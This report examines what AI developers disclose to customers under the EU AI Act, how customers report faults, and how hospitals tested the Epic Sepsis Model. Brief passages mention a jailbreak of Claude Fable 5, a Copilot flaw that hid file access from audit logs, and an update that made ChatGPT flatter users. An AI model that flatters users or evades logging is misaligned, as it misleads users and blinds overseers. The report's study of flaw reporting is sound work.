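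When asked to choose their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% of users included performance that did not match the developer's claims, and 32% included incomplete or unclear documentation. Only 18% of publishers chose documentation. When information was missing, users searched other websites, asked other people, ran their own tests or switched to a different model. Fewer than a third had managed to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

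Users rated documentation as one of the most important factors in choosing a model, which seems to conflict with the finding that downloads do not depend on it. They may have meant practical documentation, such as working examples and memory requirements, which Chae and colleagues did not count. Automatic downloads by software could also hide people's preferences, or people may care about documentation less than they say.

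### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some customers a right to information. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

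The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. The developer has to describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can be part of;
- the acceptable use policies and the licence;
- the release date and how the developer distributes the model;
- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- how the model works with other hardware and software, and the tools needed to build it into a system;
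- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable, and how the developer selected and prepared it.

The list of what a developer must tell customers does not include test results. The developer has to record them, but only for the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and for national authorities, which can request them. The list does include the number of parameters, but a hospital could not use that to learn which patients the model gets wrong. A customer could argue that the developer owes it more than the minimum, because nobody can understand a model's limitations well without seeing its test results. This reading seems reasonable, but the same article protects trade secrets, and few customers would want to go to court to find out which takes priority.

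Some customers get nothing from Article 53. It covers those who build a system, so an office that only uses a finished one has to depend on its supplier's instructions. It does not cover specialised models, such as the urgency model. Developers of free and open-source models are also exempt from the duty to inform customers, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of the training content. A model card may therefore be all that customers get for many of the models on Hugging Face.

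Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign its transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commit to keeping their documentation current and giving the relevant parts to companies that build on their models. The code also provides a standard form, and in the copy published as IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, crosses mark who should get each item. Developers should give customers their items without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs.

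A standard form makes it easier to compare models and to notice what has been left blank. But the code is voluntary and largely follows the Act's division between what customers may see and what regulators may see. It also provides less legal certainty than an official European standard would, because only a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

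### What stays missing in a hiring system

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), written by academic researchers and staff at a bank, shows how much these rules leave out. It describes a hypothetical system that helps a bank choose between job applicants. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The bank builds the system around another company's general-purpose language model, which it does not train further.

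The AI Act classifies recruitment as high-risk, so the bank has to show that its system meets detailed requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Punzi and colleagues divided these requirements into 94 items and wrote 488 questions to help developers collect the evidence. Answering them all would take one person about 81 hours at ten minutes per question, and many questions need much longer than ten minutes.

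The bank can answer some of these questions without the developer's help. One is which applicant features the bank assumes will predict job performance. The bank can remove one feature at a time from a set of CVs and see how the scores change. It can also write CVs for invented applicants from different backgrounds and compare their scores. These tests could show that the system treats two groups differently, but not why.

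The answers to other questions depend on the developer. One is whether the bank can see the whole calculation behind a score, including the parts that another company's software performs. The bank could examine some of the intermediate steps if the model is open, but has to rely much more on the developer's documents if it is closed. The table shows how Annex XII applies to four things the bank would want to know.

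| What the bank wants to know | What the developer must provide | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model treat groups differently in the developer's tests? | The type and origin of the test data | The results |
| Why does it behave as it does? | The architecture and number of parameters | Details of the training, and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Did its training data include the CVs that the bank uses for testing? | The type and origin of the training data | Enough detail to check |
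| Will the next version give the same scores? | Documentation that is kept up to date | Notice before the change, and time to test |

The last gap may be the most troublesome, because the bank remains legally responsible for the system even if an update switches it to a model the bank has never tested.

The missing information also affects the bank's recruiters and job applicants. The bank writes the recruiters' instructions, so they can know no more about the model than the bank does. A rejected applicant may have a legal right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision. The recruiter could show that a longer work history would have raised the score, but might be unable to explain why the model gives work history so much weight.

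Punzi and colleagues studied a hypothetical system and have not yet tried their questions on a real one. Their analysis shows what the law does not guarantee. A developer might choose to provide much more, but without a contract the bank would have no good way to make an unwilling developer do so.

### Leaving the rest to contracts

The Act leaves much of this problem to written agreements. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that builds a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The article's fourth paragraph, which contains this duty, does not list the specific information. The original wording, reproduced by activeMind.legal, did not include models among the things a supplier might provide. Amendments in July 2026 added them. Before that, negotiators had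 provisionally agreed to extend the duty to general-purpose developers, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

The second paragraph is more specific but covers a different situation, in which a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants. The law then treats the customer as the new provider, and the original provider must supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. That is close to what the hospital and the bank need, but the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably add such a statement to their terms of use.

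None of Article 25 applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The July amendments postponed it to these dates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. By October, only one standard was ready.

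It is unclear how the agreements will work when a customer has no direct dealings with the model's developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that reaches a model through a cloud service and has a contract with that service but perhaps none with the developer. The cloud service may not know the answers to the company's questions. The Ohio call centre was in a similar position, with a software company between it and Microsoft. Agents make this harder, because an agent that ranks job applicants might use a search engine whose owner doesn't know it has become part of a high-risk system, and so could hardly have signed an agreement about it.

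Schnurr sees some advantage in the vague wording because it lets companies adapt their agreements to very different products. But suppliers unsure how much they must share might refuse to sell for high-risk uses, including medical ones that could do a lot of good. CERRE, the research centre that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties. The worry is still plausible, since a supplier that earns very little from hospitals may prefer to lose them as customers rather than negotiate with each one.

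Standard contract terms would reduce the cost of negotiating. The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary terms, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. Public buyers in Europe have a template, the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which the Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI drafted in 2023 with the European Commission's support. A city can start from these clauses instead of the supplier's terms, which helps most when the city has no AI specialists. But the clauses bind only the supplier that signs them, so the supplier would need similar terms with the model's developer.

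Ohio has had a state policy since 2023 that sets requirements for planning, buying and governing AI, including security and privacy requirements. Court and colleagues found no equivalent for city departments, so the policy did not help the call centre. Even a simple rule requiring departments to see test results for their own kind of users before buying an AI system would have revealed the problem with Nepali before the centre began using the software.

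### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have some good reasons for not telling customers everything. A rival could use a full account of the training data and methods to build a similar model, and American bank regulators accept that vendors may withhold this information. But a hospital mainly needs to know how often the model misses particular kinds of patient. Those figures would not help anyone copy the model, although a rival might use them to win customers.

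Training data is harder to disclose, because its selection may be the most valuable thing a developer has. But customers often need to know much less than the full selection. A hospital that wants to test a model on its old records needs to know whether the model was trained on them, and the supplier can answer that without listing its other sources. If the supplier does not know, the hospital should test the model on records created after training ended.

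Developers can justify withholding other details to protect security and prevent misuse. An exact description of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. Customers can usually manage with less detail, such as what kind of request got through, how often, and what extra protection to add. For example, a customer of Claude Fable 5 who learned that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak could act on that news without knowing the technique. Developers can also publish scores from private tests without revealing the questions.

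None of these reasons is strong for faults like the one with dizzy stroke patients. An attacker gains nothing from knowing about such a fault, and a rival could not use it to build a better model. Legal risk may be a stronger motive for saying nothing. A written warning to hospitals is evidence that the supplier knew about the fault, and a patient's lawyer could later use it. Silence could be worse for the supplier if the fault harms someone and its internal test results come out in court, but a cautious manager might still prefer a general statement that the model can make mistakes. A hospital can make it harder to give only a general statement by asking in its questionnaire for every group of patients in which the model did markedly worse than average, and by making the answer part of the contract.

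## How customers report risks back to developers

Suppose a nurse at the hospital notices that the urgency model gave a low score to a woman who complained of dizziness and turned out to be having a stroke. The hospital must find out whether the model often makes this mistake, how serious it is and whom to tell. The supplier must then get the report to the right engineers, fix the fault, test the repair, warn its other customers and add a test to its next release review. The process can fail at any of these steps.

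### From the ward to the next release review

Someone at the hospital should first try to reproduce the fault by entering the same details again. The urgency model will give the same score unless the supplier has changed it. A language model may give a different answer each time, so if a fault appears in one run out of 20, an engineer who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. Five gave poor reproducibility as a reason for refusing some reports about AI. A customer can help by stating how many times it tried and how often the fault appeared.

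The supplier's engineers also need to know which version of the model the customer was using. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including some at companies that receive the reports. Developers said they need the model's name and version, how the customer accessed it, and the location, which can affect which laws apply. Most of the 12 systems either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. A customer that uses a model through another company's software may not know the version.

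Next, the hospital needs the supplier's help to judge how serious the fault is. The hospital knows how a delay affects a stroke patient, but only the supplier knows how many hospitals use the model. A fault that delays two patients a year at one hospital could delay 200 across a hundred hospitals. Researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues made a similar point about sycophancy, which may look minor in one conversation but becomes severe at scale.

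The best evidence of the fault is the patient's record, but confidentiality rules may prevent the hospital from sending it. The hospital could instead invent a patient with similar details and check that the model makes the same mistake. Confidentiality can also restrict whom the hospital tells. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's policy on security flaws, which bars people who find one from telling third parties or the public without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. If the urgency model's supplier had a similar rule for all faults, a cautious hospital might not warn a nearby one.

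Some customers will struggle to find anyone to report to. Piao and colleagues found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the vendors they studied. Only 8% of companies that provide general models lacked one, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Paying customers may be better off than these figures suggest, since many can call an account manager. But account managers usually work mainly to keep the contract and may not know which engineer to ask.

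Many public reporting channels deal mainly with security. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. Seven mentioned hallucination, in which a model makes up false information, but only one of them accepted reports about it. A model that underrates strokes has no security flaw in the usual sense, so the person sorting reports might close one about it as out of scope, even though nobody has decided that the fault is unimportant.

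The supplier and the hospital's software group may also disagree about which of them caused the problem. As with the missing blood pressure readings, each may have test results that seem to show it wasn't at fault. To settle the question, someone has to run the same patient's data through the model with and without the hospital's software. The hospital may need the supplier's help to do that, and a supplier that already blames the software has little reason to help.

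Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software because there may be no single line of code to correct. OpenAI's policy excludes some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". The supplier of the urgency model could retrain it on more stroke patients, but this might take months and would change other patients' scores. It could add a warning for dizzy patients much sooner. It could also accept the fault, as GitHub does with some risks that it considers justified by a more usable product. Piao and colleagues found commitments on service, such as response times, in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and 31% of the others, though a supplier that replies quickly may still take a long time to fix the fault.

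The hospital should test the repaired model in its own software, on several dizzy patients, in case the engineers fixed only the example it sent. With a language model, a few clean runs prove little. If the fault used to appear in one run in 20, the customer needs about 60 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower.

At this point, only one hospital knows about the fault. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The supplier also needs to add dizzy patients to its release tests, or a later version could bring the fault back. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy after an update that made its model flatter users, but customers usually have to trust that such promises are kept. The hospital can protect itself by running its invented patients through every new version, which would take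 a few minutes.

### Customers who test before the launch

Some customers can report problems while the developer can still hold the model back. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how Harvey, Shopify, bolt.new and Lovable tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, Shopify is an online shopping platform, and bolt.new and Lovable help people build apps by describing what they want. The four companies had the model for "days", but Anthropic does not say how many.

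The companies mainly tested how well the model worked. Harvey had experienced lawyers try it and ran it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own collection of legal tasks, where it scored 90.2%. A developer at bolt.new gave the model a bug that its predecessor had failed to fix at least five times, and it found the cause on the first attempt. Engineers at Shopify had it translate a large library of code into another programming language. Engineers at Lovable built apps with it to see where it was stronger and where it failed. The staff at bolt.new also waited to share their first impressions so that they wouldn't bias each other.

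None of the tests Anthropic describes mainly checked for harm, such as the model revealing one client's documents to another. These customers were testing whether they could offer the model to their own users on launch day, so they had good reason to look for failures that would annoy those users and less reason to look for harm to anyone else. Performance and risk still overlap, since a legal assistant that invents a clause is both inaccurate and dangerous.

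Anthropic says the testers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases, but its account names no change that resulted and no specific criticism of the model. One Shopify engineer said that for once there was no substantial feedback to give. A few days would probably be too short to retrain a model, though Anthropic could choose between candidate versions or postpone the launch. The account is also partly an advertisement, and one of the people praising the model is bolt.new's vice-president of marketing. It is good evidence that customers tested the model, but it does little to show that their findings changed it.

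Microsoft gave customers much longer with Copilot Cowork. Some could use it for at least two months before its general release, through an early-access programme called Frontier. Microsoft's stated aims included finding problems in real use and confirming that the safeguards worked before more people had access. Two months of ordinary work are more likely to expose a rare fault than a few days of difficult tests. However, Microsoft does not say what the customers found or what it changed as a result, so the evidence of their influence is no better than in Anthropic's case.

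A developer can't always choose its early customers freely. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to customers that the US government had approved. There were about 20, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not disclose their names. OpenAI told these customers that feedback would help it improve safety and usability before wider release. A group chosen this way might be trustworthy but still differ from the people who will eventually use the model. For example, a group without an emergency department is unlikely to ask the model about stroke patients who are dizzy.

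After Amazon's researchers found a technique that worked on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier to block it. This is better evidence that an outside company's finding can lead to a change. But Anthropic made the change after the launch, and it is unclear whether the finding would have been enough to prompt it without the US government's intervention.

### What Microsoft's 11,000 submissions include

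Most customers first use a model after its release and have to report problems through whatever channel the developer provides. Microsoft's Security Response Center investigates reported problems. In 2025 it received more than 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The company also wrote standard plans that year for handling AI incidents on 13 topics, and its staff rehearse them in exercises.

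Microsoft gives the larger figure, 11,000 submissions, in a passage about AI incidents, but does not say whether all of them concerned AI. If they did, only about 5% of AI reports became full cases, but the share was much higher if most submissions were about ordinary software. The company also does not say how many came from customers rather than security researchers, or how many described the same problem, so the figure is very weak evidence of how often customers report risks.

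Microsoft classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. Together these make up about 40%. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3%, and harm from AI for 13%. Microsoft cautions that the data are noisy and show only general trends. It attributes the 28% to people still learning what the center covers. Some of those reports may also have described real problems that fell outside the center's definition, as a report about stroke patients might. Microsoft does not say how many cases led to a repair or how long the repairs took.

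Microsoft describes one repair in detail. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which customers use to see who opened what. A separate set of Microsoft's own logs had captured the activity. The company searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and corrected the audit log. The report that led to this change came from researchers rather than customers, and it concerned a product already in use. Customers could hardly have noticed the flaw, because the entries were missing from the log they would have checked. Microsoft does not say whether it told the customers whose logs had been incomplete.

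### A shared system for reporting flaws

Security researchers have spent about 30 years working out how to report flaws in ordinary software. In the usual arrangement, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for flaws in machine-learning models. In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to pass a report to every company the flaw affects.

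The existing forms that Longpre and colleagues compared in their later study have between 7 and 53 fields and sort flaws into different categories, so someone who fills in one form has to start again for the next. Their alternative, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. People who answer yes to the last question get directions to the proper authorities, because attaching an illegal picture as evidence could itself be a crime. Everyone else must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

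The short list of required fields is a compromise. Developers wanted more detail to help them sort reports quickly, but the people who write reports warned that a long form would deter them. Security researchers also feared that slightly different versions of one attack could flood the system. Longpre and colleagues consulted people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none from hospitals, banks or other ordinary customers, so the form may suit professional testers better than users such as nurses.

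Testers also need legal protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage this testing by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. A ban could be even worse for a customer, because it would lose the model its product depends on.

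Developers have reason to be careful about promising testers legal protection, because a real attacker can also claim to be testing in good faith. Anthropic's policy addresses this by allowing only the minimum testing needed to prove that a flaw exists. Piao and colleagues found promises of legal protection in 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the rest.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a standard version of this promise. According to HackerOne (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The announcement does not name any company that has adopted it. The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls,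 so if a hospital tests a product that one company built on another's model, a promise from the product maker would not bind the model's developer.

The hardest part of the proposal is sharing reports between companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak that works on one language model often works on others, so a customer that tells only its own supplier may leave many people exposed. Developers have little incentive to pass reports to competitors, and they may need different amounts of time to respond. If one developer can repair the flaw in a week and another needs three months, publishing early helps attackers, but waiting leaves both developers' customers uninformed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore lets the person who writes a report choose which developers, security agencies and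 databases receive it, instead of storing reports centrally.

Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way, and a demo is online. Security researchers have tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, which led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs.

Sharing could also reveal faults that no single customer would notice. Suppose each hospital sees three dizzy stroke patients a year and the model gets one wrong. One mistake looks like bad luck, but a hundred hospitals' combined records would show 100 mistakes among 300 patients. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of harm from developers and users, as they already do in other fields. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports about aviation safety for the US aviation regulator. According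 to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must already track and report serious incidents in the EU. That duty does not cover a specialised product like the urgency model.

### How much power customers have

A supplier is more likely to act on a report if ignoring it would be expensive. Suppose that retraining the urgency model would cost $300,000 and that a small hospital pays $40,000 a year for it. If the hospital threatens to leave, the supplier might save money by letting the hospital go. A chain of 30 such hospitals pays $1.2 million a year, so if the chain made the same threat, the supplier would probably arrange a meeting within days.

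Customers have the most power before they sign a contract. A large buyer can insist on a trial or delay the purchase until the supplier has fixed any faults it finds. Under Microsoft's rules for using other companies' AI applications, its staff may start with a small pilot. They have to write an incident plan and work with the original developer on faults where feasible. A supplier has good reason to answer Microsoft's questions because it would want to keep Microsoft as a customer, but it might not reply to a small clinic that adopted the same rules.

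Switching suppliers is harder once the product is in use. The hospital would have to connect a new model to its records, retrain its nurses and repeat its tests, and might have to keep paying the old supplier until the contract ended. The new model could also have the same fault, particularly if both suppliers trained on similar records. Large customers face these costs too, and theirs may be higher, but they can more easily afford to run both models while they decide.

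Small customers can still have a lot of influence if many of them complain at once. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Hardly any of those users could have negotiated with the company individually, but there were many of them and anyone could see the problem. Fewer hospitals use a given specialised model, its faults are harder to see, and the hospitals may not know who the supplier's other customers are. They could gain some of the same influence by buying as a group or by agreeing to tell each other about faults, if their contracts allow it.

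## What customers found when they tested models themselves

A hospital that tests a purchased model on its own patients can learn things the supplier did not report and may not know. The best evidence about such tests comes from American hospitals, because some have published their results and national surveys have asked more than 2,000 of them whether they test models. The best-known test, published in 2021, examined a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection that can cause organ failure. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives.

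### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model when the study of Michigan Medicine patients came out.

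Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked this figure on past patients of the university's hospitals. They examined about 38,500 stays by nearly 27,700 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 7% of the stays. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, the threshold the hospital had adopted.

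The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of those without sepsis (its specificity). The table applies these rates to 1,000 stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already begun to treat many of the patients it correctly flagged, so the number of correct alerts overstates its contribution. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 stays. Staff would therefore have to answer about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

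Some hospitals might accept that trade-off, since untreated sepsis can kill, but needless alerts burden staff. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco who wrote a commentary on the study, described warnings that appeared two or three times a day, including for a patient whose lung disease caused the symptoms. In MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Habib said the warnings made nurses wonder whether they were failing their patients.

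The same article reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, which misreads the AUC. According to the table, the model was right in 795 of 1,000 stays, or about 80%. A program that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time, despite being useless.

### Why the hospital's result was so much worse

Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. It also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used medical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong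 but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients.

The timing of the scores matters even more. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model uses the order as an input and raises the patient's score at 12:15, and at 1:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis 45 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected it.

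*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. The researchers calculated the model's results three times, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
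| Scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had shown any suspicion, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be because the model has fewer test results early in a patient's stay. Still, a supplier could truthfully advertise a score of 0.87 for a model that gives doctors almost no useful warning. A customer comparing suppliers' figures needs to ask which predictions each supplier counted.

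Results also depend on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that range comes from differences in method, but the range is still a good reason not to assume that Michigan's result applies everywhere.

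### Epic's reply, and a second version

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company as saying that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses.

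Choosing a different threshold could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76, because the AUC takes every possible threshold into account. Hospitals need to choose thresholds that suit their staff, but a committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen 6 for actual use, and Kamran and colleagues report that Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases.

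Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same 183 patients to show how little the model added. Both sides reported the number correctly but disagreed about whether finding those patients justified all the other alerts, which each hospital has to decide for itself.

The researchers had criticised the secrecy around such models, and Epic replied that its customers could see the full formula and accuracy measurements. That would help a hospital with data scientists, but a hospital could not learn from the formula alone how well the model would work on its own patients.

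Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals train it on their own records. These changes address the main criticisms of the first version, although it is unclear how much hospitals' tests prompted them.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the four systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

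| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUCs were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But about three-quarters or more of its alerts were still false. The thresholds also varied so much that hospitals could not safely copy each other's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

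The last row of the table matters too. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so the results don't show how well it works unadjusted.

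In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### How many hospitals test their models

In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey for 2023, 65% of the 2,425 hospitals analyzed used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias, meaning that a model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others.

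*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals tested for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the apparent improvement over the earlier figures comes from a change in what the analysts counted. Hospitals reported whether they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models, or didn't know. The 82% includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, whereas the earlier 61% seems to include only those that had tested all or most. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figure, 62.6%, for hospitals that answered "all" or "most" in the 2023 survey.

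The results in the next table count the answers in the same way for both years.

| Hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most of their models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few of their models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most of their models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few of their models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed, but more of them tested all or most of their models. This increase is probably real, because the question and the way of counting were the same in both years. But it is only one year's change, some of the hospitals that answered were different, and the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. The analysts adjusted for the types of hospital that tend not to reply, but could not adjust for hospitals that did not reply because they had done no testing.

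The survey had no question about how thorough the tests were, so a hospital could answer yes whether it had run a study like Michigan's or spent a few hours checking results in a spreadsheet. It could also answer yes if the test used data from elsewhere in its health system, even though the sepsis model's results varied a lot from one hospital to another.

Some respondents knew little about their hospital's models, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology. In 2024, 15% did not know whether the hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to nearly 17% in a year, and these hospitals will struggle to report faults to the developer.

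### Hospitals that cannot easily test

The improvement in 2024 did not reach many of the hospitals with the fewest resources. The table shows Chang and colleagues' figures for the share of hospitals of each kind that tested all or most of their models for accuracy.

| Kind of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Critical access (very small and usually remote) | 59% | 59% |
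| All others | 63% | 74% |
| Customers of the leading records supplier | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other records suppliers | 53% | 52% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in larger systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models at all, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. These comparisons do not show which disadvantage matters most, since an independent hospital may also be small, rural and short of money.

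Hospitals that build their own models test them more often than hospitals that buy models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the 2023 researchers, who think this is probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. They also found more testing at hospitals with high profit margins. About a quarter of the hospitals that used models got all of them from their records supplier. Hospitals that only buy models start out knowing less about how those models work, so they arguably have more to learn from testing.

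Testing also varied with a model's purpose. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were the most likely to test them, and those that used models to follow up outpatients or automate billing were less likely. It is sensible to test the riskiest models most closely, but a model that wrongly leaves someone off a follow-up list can also do serious harm, and nobody may notice.

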